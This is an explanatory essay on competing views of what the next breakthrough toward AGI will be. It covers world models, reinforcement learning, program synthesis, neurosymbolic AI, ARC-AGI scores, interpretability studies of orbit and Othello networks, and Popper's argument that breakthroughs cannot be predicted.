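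LeCun's comparison with a child also creates a problem for his own method. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as much video, yet it needs help with the intermediate steps of moving a cup, which a four-year-old does not. Children also touch, push and drop things, so perhaps watching contributes less than he suggests, or a child's brain may start with more structure than the network does.

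LeCun predicts that language models will never reach human-level intelligence through scaling, and he calls the belief that they will "simply false". He expects the next breakthrough to be a machine that learns how the physical world works mainly by watching, then uses that knowledge to plan long tasks it has never practiced.

Defenders of scaling can reply that a network may need a world model to predict text well, in which case today's models have already begun to build one. They can also use scaling to build world models directly. In September 2026, World Labs released *Atlas*, a network that learns from text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates up to a minute of video. The company says Atlas improves with more training compute, and it expects this to continue. If so, predicting pixels may be less wasteful than LeCun believes. However, World Labs is judging its own product, and generating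 a convincing kitchen doesn't show that a network can choose the right actions in one.

Scale helps JEPAs as well. Assran and colleagues gained 4 percentage points on a set of recognition tests by using more video, a larger network, longer training and sharper images. They also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which then answered questions about videos very well for its size. So a laboratory could add LeCun's method to a language model without giving up anything it already has.

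### Learning from experience

Sutton's hostility to language models surprises many people because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* provides the scaling view with its main historical argument. He objects to them on the essay's own grounds, because a model that learns by predicting what people wrote gets its knowledge from people, much as earlier programs got theirs from their designers. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called such models a dead end.

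In slides for the Deep RL Course, Sutton quotes his 2021 paper with Silver and two others, in which they argue that intelligence can be understood as serving "the maximisation of reward". He adds that to know something is to predict experience. This view of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in many environments, but Sutton cares more about how the agent learns. He thinks it should learn from what happens to it after it acts.

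Reinforcement learning supplies the method. Rewards often arrive late, so the agent has to learn to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to do this in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning, and Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm. After every step, the agent makes this update:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

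- V(s) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it can still collect from situation s.
- r is the reward it has just received, and s′ is the situation it is in now.
- γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that come later.
- The bracket is the surprise, meaning the difference between how things look now and how they looked a moment ago. α sets how far the agent shifts its estimate in response.

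Suppose a delivery robot expects 10 points from entering a corridor. It enters, receives no points, and reaches a closed door, a position it values at 6. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 6 − 10 = −4, so the corridor's value drops from 10 to 9.6. The robot updates this estimate before the delivery ends, without a person showing it the right route.

Companies already train language models with reinforcement learning, but only after training them on an enormous amount of human text, and they usually stop updating a model's parameters once they release it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that new agents will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". Sutton wants agents to never stop learning. He has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* the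 two defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so adjusting them for a new task can erase what it learned before. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and points to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units so the network always has fresh ones to learn with. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

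Silver, who led the development of Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, wants to remove human data from training altogether. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe his planned "superlearner" as having "No pre-training. No imitation." They are investors in the company, so their enthusiasm counts for little, but their description shows how far he intends to go. The system is supposed to discover everything for itself, from basic movements to scientific ideas.

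The best evidence for learning from experience comes from games. Silver's later program AlphaZero became better than any person at chess and Go without studying human games. According to the newsletter onepercentrule, Silver has also described a DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning to invent its own learning algorithm, which then beat the ones people had designed. But a game gives an exact score, and a computer can play millions of rounds overnight, while experience in the real world comes more slowly. Transformer points out that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, while a teenager in Florida can qualify for a license after 50 supervised hours. The car has had far more experience, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference.

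If Sutton is right, the next breakthrough will be an agent that keeps learning for as long as it is in use, with no separate training phase. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, summarizes him as arguing that such an agent would make the present approach obsolete. Patel doubts that such an agent has to come first.

In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are versions of the same thing. Predicting the next token is like playing a game that lasts one move, with a reward for matching what the writer chose. Human text then gives the model a good starting point for longer games. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human-written data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels are limited, but industrial civilization probably needed them to develop solar panels. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors of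 the kind Sutton describes.

The comparison with a one-move game leaves out the effect of a learner's actions on what happens next, which Sutton cares about. In the first stage of training, the model predicts text that someone has already written, so its predictions don't change what comes next, even when they are wrong. The second stage partly fixes this, since a model that writes faulty code gets feedback when the code fails.

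A product could also learn continually without changing its parameters, by keeping notes and reading them before each job. Patel's example of the video editor would be a reasonable test. If a model that keeps good notes becomes as useful to him in six months as a human editor does, the missing ability didn't need a new architecture. If it keeps adding notes but its edits stay mediocre, that would support Sutton's view.

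### Searching for programs

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he objects that neural networks need too many examples. He left Google after ten years and founded a laboratory called Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The name comes from two Greek words for intuitive understanding and logical reasoning. Ndea's first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification.

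A puzzle like those in Chollet's ARC test might show three pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the second grid is the first flipped left to right, with its largest shape painted red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A program-synthesis system might proceed as follows.

1. It starts with a small language of basic operations, such as flip, crop, find the largest shape and repaint.
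2. It strings operations together into candidate programs.
3. It runs each candidate on the three examples and rejects any that gets one wrong.
4. It runs a surviving program, preferably the shortest, on the new grid.

Three examples can be enough, because a short program that reproduces all of them exactly is unlikely to do so by luck. A neural network that learns by many small adjustments normally needs far more examples.

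The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, programs six operations long. Testing them all at a million a second would take over four hours. For programs ten operations long, it would take about 3,100 years.

Learned guidance makes the search feasible. A neural network uses the examples to rank which operations are likely to come next, much as a mathematician has a feeling for which approach to try. If the search follows only the top four operations at each step, about a million ten-step programs remain (4¹⁰), and testing them takes one second. Even if the right operation is among the top four 95% of the time, the search will find a given ten-step program only about 60% of the time, because all ten steps must be right (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

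The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* presents this combination as a different path from that of other AI laboratories. Ndea admits that the field is young. In a text reproduced on the job site Zero G Talent, it compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, just before deep learning came to dominate AI research. That comparison is hard to evaluate because a field can look much the same at this stage whether or not it later succeeds. Ndea adds that every leading laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis, but most regard it as a small part of what AGI requires, while Ndea considers it as important as deep learning.

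Some of the clearest successes of guided search have come from elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has a language model propose changes to a program, runs the new versions and keeps the ones that score best. Ndea aims to build AI that can invent and discover independently. For Chollet, the next breakthrough would therefore be a system that, given a handful of examples of a new kind of problem, quickly writes a program that captures the rule.

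Proponents of scaling can argue that their models already search over programs with learned guidance. A coding agent writes a program, runs it against tests, reads the errors and tries again, with a scaled-up language model guiding the search. *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), a tutorial at the programming languages conference POPL, says large language models have "fundamentally remodeled" program synthesis, though it also calls them opaque. Scaled-up models now also solve nearly all puzzles of the kind Chollet published in 2019.

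Chollet could answer that a model trained on most of the world's public code brings a great deal of prior knowledge to the task, which counts against it under his definition of intelligence. The laboratories are unlikely to care as long as the programs work, since efficiency matters to them when it saves money. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. In his view, a machine that needs a billion examples to learn what a child learns from three will eventually meet a problem that has too few examples for it to learn from.

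### Neural networks and symbols

Marcus thinks intelligence requires abstract rules that hold even in unfamiliar cases. Anyone who understands that adding zero leaves a number unchanged can apply the rule to a number nobody has ever written down. A neural network that has seen a million additions may get most additions right but still fail on an unusual one, because it relies on resemblance to earlier cases. Classical AI programs, by contrast, followed rules perfectly but couldn't recognize a cat.

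Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine the benefits of neural networks and symbolic software. In a simple version, when someone asks a chatbot for the exact product of two long numbers, the language model turns the question into a line of code. Ordinary software, the symbolic part, runs the code and guarantees the arithmetic, and the model puts the answer into a sentence. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network similarly suggests steps in a proof, and a formal checker accepts only valid ones.

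Marcus counts AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and any chatbot that runs code as neurosymbolic successes. He was most impressed by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after a leak of its source code revealed a 3,167-line block of conventional code with 486 branch points, largely if-then rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he argued that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

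The leaked code doesn't show what made Claude Code good. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so it would be strange to find none in the software around a language model. Marcus reports no test of whether the code or the model mattered more. Such a test would run the same code with an older, weaker model, then run the newer model with much simpler code, and see which change hurt performance more.

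Marcus has better evidence in an experiment by Timothy Duggan and three colleagues. He reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a neurosymbolic hybrid used almost a hundred times less energy than its purely neural competitor. But he acknowledges that the hybrid was built for one purpose, and that he would prefer a general system that could work out what each situation requires.

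Sutton warns against hand-built structure of this kind. He told Nature that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Networks improve through many tiny adjustments, but an if-then rule can't be adjusted slightly because it either fires or doesn't. Systems such as AlphaProof avoid this problem by keeping the symbolic part fixed and training only the network that uses it.

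The laboratories have adopted much of what Marcus recommends. Their models learn during training when to use a calculator, run a program or look something up. An advocate of scaling would say that the network has learned to use tools, as people do, and that this doesn't make it a hybrid any more than it makes a person one. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, draws the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's and xAI's models. Both sides agree about what the systems do but disagree about whether to credit the symbols or the scaled-up network. Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI is also broad enough that almost any useful system will satisfy it.

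His forecasts about what comes next are more specific. He thinks combining networks and symbols is a starting point, and that trustworthy AI also needs explicit knowledge, dependable reasoning and world models. He laid out this four-part program in 2020, and says the first part has come true and the other three will follow. His view implies that the next breakthrough will be a general system that stores its knowledge in a form people can inspect, and reasons from it without the erratic mistakes of today's models.

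### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever agrees with the critics' conclusion but has not publicly backed any of the four proposals. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to take deep learning seriously. According to Transformer, he dates the first age of research from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks a second age of research has now begun.

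He says that during the age of scaling, everyone knew to buy more processors, gather more data and train a larger model. Now that the models are so large, he expects the next big improvement to depend on somebody having a good idea. He doesn't say what the idea is, so his forecast would come true if LeCun, Sutton, Chollet, Marcus or someone unknown turned out to be right.

In 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence to pursue his own research. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that the company had raised $3 billion and was reportedly worth as much as $30 billion.

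Other critics have found backers too. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company was less than three months old at the time. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has also raised $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The investment firm Sequoia has backed Ineffable Intelligence, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is designing computing infrastructure with it.

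Investors may have put in these sums without expecting the new methods to win. AMI was valued at about $4.5 billion after the investment. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing would put its expected value at $10 billion, and might invest. Nvidia, one of AMI's investors, also sells processors to the laboratories that are scaling language models, so it does well whichever approach succeeds.

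It may be years before anyone can judge these companies' methods by their revenue. Financial Express quotes AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company starts with fundamental research and, unlike a typical applied AI startup, can't release a product in three months. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that his colleague Michael Rabbat described AMI in September as still in a "research and building phase".

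In March, LeBrun also made a forecast with a deadline, unlike most in this dispute, predicting that within six months every company would be calling itself a world-model company to raise money.

### Different next breakthroughs

Suppose five teams each build a robot to repair boilers, and each robot encounters a type of boiler it has never seen. The teams would hope for different things.

- LeCun's robot has watched years of video. Before it turns a valve, it predicts what the pressure will do, and it plans the whole repair this way.
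- Sutton and Silver's robot is clumsy at first, but it learns from every boiler it touches. In its fifth year it is still improving, and nobody has ever sent it back for retraining.
- Chollet's robot presses the buttons a few times, watches the lights, and writes a twelve-line program that correctly describes how the controls work.
- Marcus's robot has an explicit list of parts and safety rules. It can show an inspector that no step in its plan will open the gas valve while the flame is out.
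- Amodei and Brockman's robot runs on a bigger language model that has read every boiler manual on the internet and practiced on thousands of simulated repairs. It simply fixes the boiler.

One team's success wouldn't prove the others wrong, but the critics do contradict each other on several points. Marcus wants to build human knowledge into AI systems, while Silver wants to do without human data and Sutton regards hand-built rules as a trap. LeCun expects an agent to learn mostly by watching, before it does anything, whereas Sutton thinks learning begins when the agent acts.

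Researchers are already combining the proposals. LeCun's full design includes a component that acts and learns from the consequences, which brings it closer to Sutton's. Chollet's guided search fits Marcus's description of neurosymbolic AI. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proposes neurosymbolic JEPA predictors for robots, which combine LeCun's architecture with the kind of method he has called incompatible with neural networks. If such a robot learned to fix boilers, LeCun and Marcus could both cite it as support for their views, and so could Brockman if the predictor needed 100,000 processors.

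## Why the same evidence leaves experts apart

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet, Marcus and the laboratory heads can all read the same papers and try the same models, yet they disagree about what, if anything, is missing. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts to find out why people like them disagree. In earlier surveys, machine-learning researchers had predicted dates, which showed how far apart they were but not why. Cremer interviewed philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, and asked questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do.

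All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful, but together they named 40 limits that might keep it from reaching HLMI. Cremer defined HLMI as performing like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that paid work requires, a lower bar than the one used in the large surveys. Optimists expected more data, more computing power and modest improvements to overcome the limits, or doubted that intelligence needed the missing skill. Pessimists thought overcoming the limits would require new ideas.

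The interviews took place before GPT-3. One of the 40 limits was that networks were bad at forming and parsing grammatical sentences, which hardly anyone would list today. Cremer also picked her experts for variety, so the study can't show how common each view was. Her explanation of the disagreement holds up better than the list. She found five questions that optimists and pessimists both used to support their opposite conclusions.

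### Five open questions

Experts disagree about whether neural networks form abstract concepts. A network that labels photographs of chairs correctly may have learned what a chair is, or only what chair photographs tend to look like. Optimists were impressed that networks learn useful ways to represent the world without people building them in. Pessimists thought the networks still lacked real abstractions, the kind a person can take from one setting and use in another. Recent results support a weaker claim than either. For instance, LeCun's small LeWorldModel is much more sensitive to an object's position than to its color, which is a modest form of abstraction.

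On generalization, the optimists pointed out that trained networks do well on test examples they have never seen. The pessimists replied that test examples usually resemble the training data, and that networks fail when they don't. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) calls this brittleness and says that researchers didn't fully understand its source. Later results have favored the optimists, with models now solving many kinds of problems that they couldn't solve in 2020. But the training data has also grown so much that it is hard to be sure any problem resembles nothing in it.

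Cremer's third question was whether machines need explanatory models, meaning compact accounts of what causes what, and whether deep learning can produce them. A pessimist has to show both that such models are necessary and that networks can't learn them, while an optimist only has to rebut one of those claims. The best recent evidence comes from networks trained on planetary orbits.

Planning divided the experts in a similar way. Optimists thought long-range planning might emerge by itself as networks grew and their environments became more complicated, while pessimists expected the networks to learn shortcuts. Language models can now carry out long programming projects, but they learned to do this partly by practicing on problems with checkable answers, so planning didn't emerge from predicting text alone. Robots are behind language models. V-JEPA 2, for example, still needed intermediate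 goals to move a cup.

The last question was whether a machine has to learn by acting on the real world. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, and someone who only watched barometers might not find that out. Optimists can answer that simulations, or a large enough record of other people's actions, would teach the same lesson. V-JEPA 2 got nearly all its data from watching, but it also needed some examples of actions and their results. Silver would still have machines learn mainly from experience. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) covers a talk Silver gave in Heidelberg about machines that learn like babies.

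Cremer later tried to turn the interviews into a warning system. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) rewrote the limits as milestones and drew arrows from each milestone to those it would make easier to reach. They suggested three "canaries", which are milestones with many outgoing arrows, so reaching one should be a sign of faster progress elsewhere.

- Variable binding, which requires separate, reusable representations. Someone who understands "x gave y to z" can put any three names into it. They expected this ability to help with grammar, mathematics and forming concepts.
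- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognize when it applies and use it again. They expected it to allow continual learning.
- Positing unobservables, or using concepts that nobody can see in a picture, such as number or intention.

They drew the map themselves as an illustration and called it far from definitive. A more basic problem is that the milestones have no tests attached. Brockman and Sutton could agree on everything the models do and still disagree about whether flexible memory has arrived. Brockman could point to models that store knowledge and reuse it by writing notes and rereading them, and Sutton could object that the network's parameters stay fixed after release.

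### ARC-AGI

Chollet's colored-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, produce a score. Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many moves the player makes.

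Leading models scored a few percent on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%. Scores then rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests (*ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all 2026).

| Version 3 result | Score |
|---|---|
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
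| July 2026, Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so 62.7% is the number to compare with other companies' scores. The other harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the material a model has in view as it works.

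OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web headlined its 2026 report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

Advocates of scaling can easily defend their view by pointing out that a prominent critic of large neural networks designed three successive tests around what he thought they lacked, and general learning methods overcame each of them, the last within six months. They can also treat the gap between the harnesses as unimportant, since Brockman has already said that he regards the way a system stores its memories as a detail.

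Critics can reply that under Chollet's definition, a score means little until someone accounts for the knowledge and practice behind it. Companies don't publish what their models trained on, and they had a strong incentive to train on similar games. Marcus could add that if a better harness (the software around the model) raised the score by 37 points, the network wasn't supplying everything the task required. Running an older model in both harnesses would show how much of the improvement depends on having a strong model.

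Chollet had anticipated high scores. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on version 1 of his ARC-AGI test, he called the result a genuine advance but denied that o3 was AGI. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. By that standard, how long each new test lasts matters more than whether any one test has been saturated. Version 1 lasted about five years, and version 2 about one. Version 3 was more than half solved after six months, even on the standard harness. These shrinking lifespans are evidence against the critics by Chollet's own standard, although part of the speed is probably due to the tests' growing fame, which gives companies more reason to prepare for them.

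### Orbits and board games

A test score measures a network's output. Researchers have also tried to find out what is inside networks by training small ones on worlds so simple that everyone knows the correct model.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of the force behind them. They chose the solar system because Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses was enough to predict their positions before Newton found the force that explained the ellipses. Newton's law also explained much that had nothing to do with planets.

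They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It became extremely accurate and could also handle solar systems it hadn't seen. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on planets and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had worked out Newton's mechanics should find this easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

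F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The predictions were poor. To see what law the network was following instead, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of the planet's mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that together predicted orbits very well.

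Experiments with the board game Othello had seemed to show the opposite. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a network can learn from lists of moves alone. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recount how Li and colleagues trained such a network in 2023, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network but only 1.7% of the time on the trained one, so the network had apparently learned to work out the position from the moves.

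Skeptics can object that a probe might learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, so Yuan and Søgaard used a different method. They trained seven language models on Othello and tested whether a simple mathematical transformation could align one model's internal representations with another's. The representations matched closely, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy without any paired examples. It is unlikely that all seven models made up the same wrong board.

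The models were weaker at looking ahead. After training on the largest set of artificial games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, and on real championship games it was above 20%.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello, and their method helps explain why the studies reach different conclusions. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a few examples. They then checked whether the network gave the same label to games that reach the same board, and whether it often gave different labels to games that reach different boards. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, while the same network without any Othello training scored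 0.708. Four other network designs improved on this measure after learning the game, but all five got worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues used one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned just enough about the board to predict a move.

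These results are compatible. Probes show that the network contains information about the board, while the labeling test shows that it makes little use of the board when it learns something new. Whether the network has a "world model" depends on whether the term means containing that information or using it to learn. If a world model is just an internal representation that lets a system predict what comes next, even the orbit network has one.

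In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues explained in *From Kepler to Newton* why the orbit network had failed, and they got a transformer to succeed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Each bin was about two million kilometers wide, and the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. It never fully learned which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal map turned circular orbits into fuzzy clouds. A network needs to represent how far a planet is from the sun to work out a force that depends on that distance.

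They made three changes.

1. They gave the network plain numbers instead of bins, so that nearby positions looked similar from the start.
2. Small errors in plain numbers build up from one prediction to the next, so they added random noise to the positions during training. The network then learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.
3. They let the network see only the most recent positions.

With the first two changes, the network behaved like Kepler and fitted an ellipse to everything it had seen. The third made it behave like Newton, and representations of force appeared inside it. The reason is that Newton's laws allow an approximate prediction from two positions:

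next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The middle term continues the planet's present motion, and the last term bends it toward the sun. Without a long history to fit a curve to, the network does best by computing the acceleration, which gives it the force.

Scaling up would have been an inefficient substitute for these changes. In a simplified version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the network's map grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Representing each bin with more than eight numbers barely helped.

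An optimist can point out that an ordinary transformer learned Newtonian mechanics after three small adjustments, none of which included anything about gravity. A pessimist can reply that the people who made the adjustments already knew the answer. Restricting the network to recent positions made sense because, under Newton's laws, recent positions are enough to predict motion. Nobody would know which restriction to choose in a field whose laws are still undiscovered. After these experiments, optimists can no longer reasonably claim that accurate prediction guarantees an understanding of causes, nor can pessimists claim that transformers are incapable of finding a physical law.

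### Beliefs about history

Some scholars think experiments like these miss the real source of the dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the debate over AGI is mainly about history and how technology changes. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will transform society, from skeptics, who doubt it. They say anyone who takes a side must answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence is possible outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

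A good example is the long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, so the two were looking at largely the same numbers. Kurzweil saw exponential growth, while Modis saw the beginning of an S-curve, which rises just as steeply at first and then levels off.

It is hard to distinguish exponential growth from an S-curve using early data. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32 if it grows exponentially and 31 if it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years the values are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970. Someone with five years of slightly noisy data has to choose between the curves on other grounds, such as a general belief about whether growth runs into limits.

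But such beliefs do lead to predictions that can fail. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the figure for the United States at about 92% and rising, though Modis had warned that his number was only notional. They also cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years because each new idea takes more effort to find, a measurement that bears directly on whether progress will accelerate.

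The question about biology matters less to forecasters than to philosophers, because a forecast about what machines will do doesn't need to take a position on whether they really think. John Searle argued that a machine can't really think, however well it performs. Even if he is right, a machine could still meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and put people out of work.

Fisher and Severini are therefore persuasive about the claims they mainly have in mind, those about the long-term transformation of society. They accept that many scientific debates about AI, such as how far today's methods can scale, are technical. The dispute over methods is mostly technical too. Liu and colleagues, for example, found out why the orbit network failed without relying on a philosophy of history.

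### What experiments can change

Experts who disagree about AI may differ in their facts, definitions, prior beliefs or interests, and usually in several of these at once. Experiments are best at settling disagreements about facts. In 2025 it was an open question whether a transformer could learn a force law, and researchers answered it with a few months of work. Another factual question is whether language models would improve as much in the standard harness if they had never practiced on similar games. A company could answer it by training one model with the games and one without.

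Experiments can't settle what "intelligence" or "world model" ought to mean, but researchers can still agree on a definition for a single test, as Bengio and Marcus did when they endorsed the same ten-part scale for AGI. Chollet and Brockman could do the same without giving up their own theories.

Prior beliefs change slowly even when experts reason correctly. An optimist might give an 80% probability to the claim that today's methods are enough for AGI, while a pessimist gives it 10%. Both agree that a new result was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so by the standard rule for updating probabilities, each multiplies the odds by three. The optimist goes from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%, and the pessimist goes from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. They are still 67 percentage points apart, compared with 70 before. After four independent results of the same strength, though, the pessimist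 would be at 90%.

This works only if they agree about how strong the evidence is. A pessimist who thinks a company would have reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 anyway, just by practicing on enough similar games, has no reason to change their forecast, however many such scores appear. Much of the dispute about AI seems to have this problem. People argue about what a result means after they have seen it, when each side already knows which interpretation supports its view.

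Experts' own interests make the disagreement worse. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* takes it as obvious that any field has self-serving reasons to hype itself. Its writers also mention that the confusion caused by the hype led them to write a book, so there is a market for skepticism too. LeCun, Silver and Chollet all run companies or laboratories that depend on scaling not being enough. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses people worried about AI as either naive or hoping to profit from regulation. They also report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributes part of his pessimism to being "mildly depressed".

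People will still own shares whatever an experiment shows, but an independent tester can limit how much that matters. Without ARC Prize's standard harness, the public might have heard only the 99.9% figure.

Cremer proposed that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. ARC-AGI comes close to this, since a critic sets the tasks and laboratories attempt them, but the two sides have no written agreement about what each score would mean. In March 2026, when the best score was 0.50%, Chollet and OpenAI could have written down which harness would count, what practice was allowed, and how far a score above 60% within a year would change their views. With that agreement, at least one of them would have had something to concede in September.

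## The argument that breakthroughs cannot be predicted in principle

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict ideas that people have not had yet. He thought the obstacle was logical, so better data would not remove it. If he is right, forecasters cannot predict which new method will produce the next breakthrough in AI, whatever evidence they have. An agreement between Chollet and OpenAI about test scores would help them assess only ideas that somebody has already had.

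### Popper's five steps

Popper attacked "historicism", his name for theories whose proponents claim to have found the laws of history. His main example was Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to socialism. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (O'Hear, 2024), Popper wanted to remove the intellectual support for revolutionary politics of that kind. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) takes Popper's five-step argument from the preface of his book.

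1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism depends on such a theory, so it collapses.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming methods of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

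The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He admitted that this remark was not a proof, but said he had a formal one showing that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Popper's proof applies first to a single predictor, such as a computer that will finish a long calculation on Friday. To predict on Wednesday what it will print on Friday, the computer would have to reach the answer by Wednesday, and the answer would then no longer be Friday's result. A shortcut doesn't help, since it would only be a faster way to finish the calculation. Popper then treats a whole society as one large predictor, made up of people who pool their results, and concludes that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

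Prediction is also difficult when the prediction can change the outcome. *Self Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, describes an argument that a complete causal prediction of one's own decision leads to an infinite regress. The prediction may influence the decision, so it has to account for its own influence, then for the influence of that correction, and so on. In McDonough's political example, capitalists could read Marx's published account of capitalism's weaknesses and fix them.

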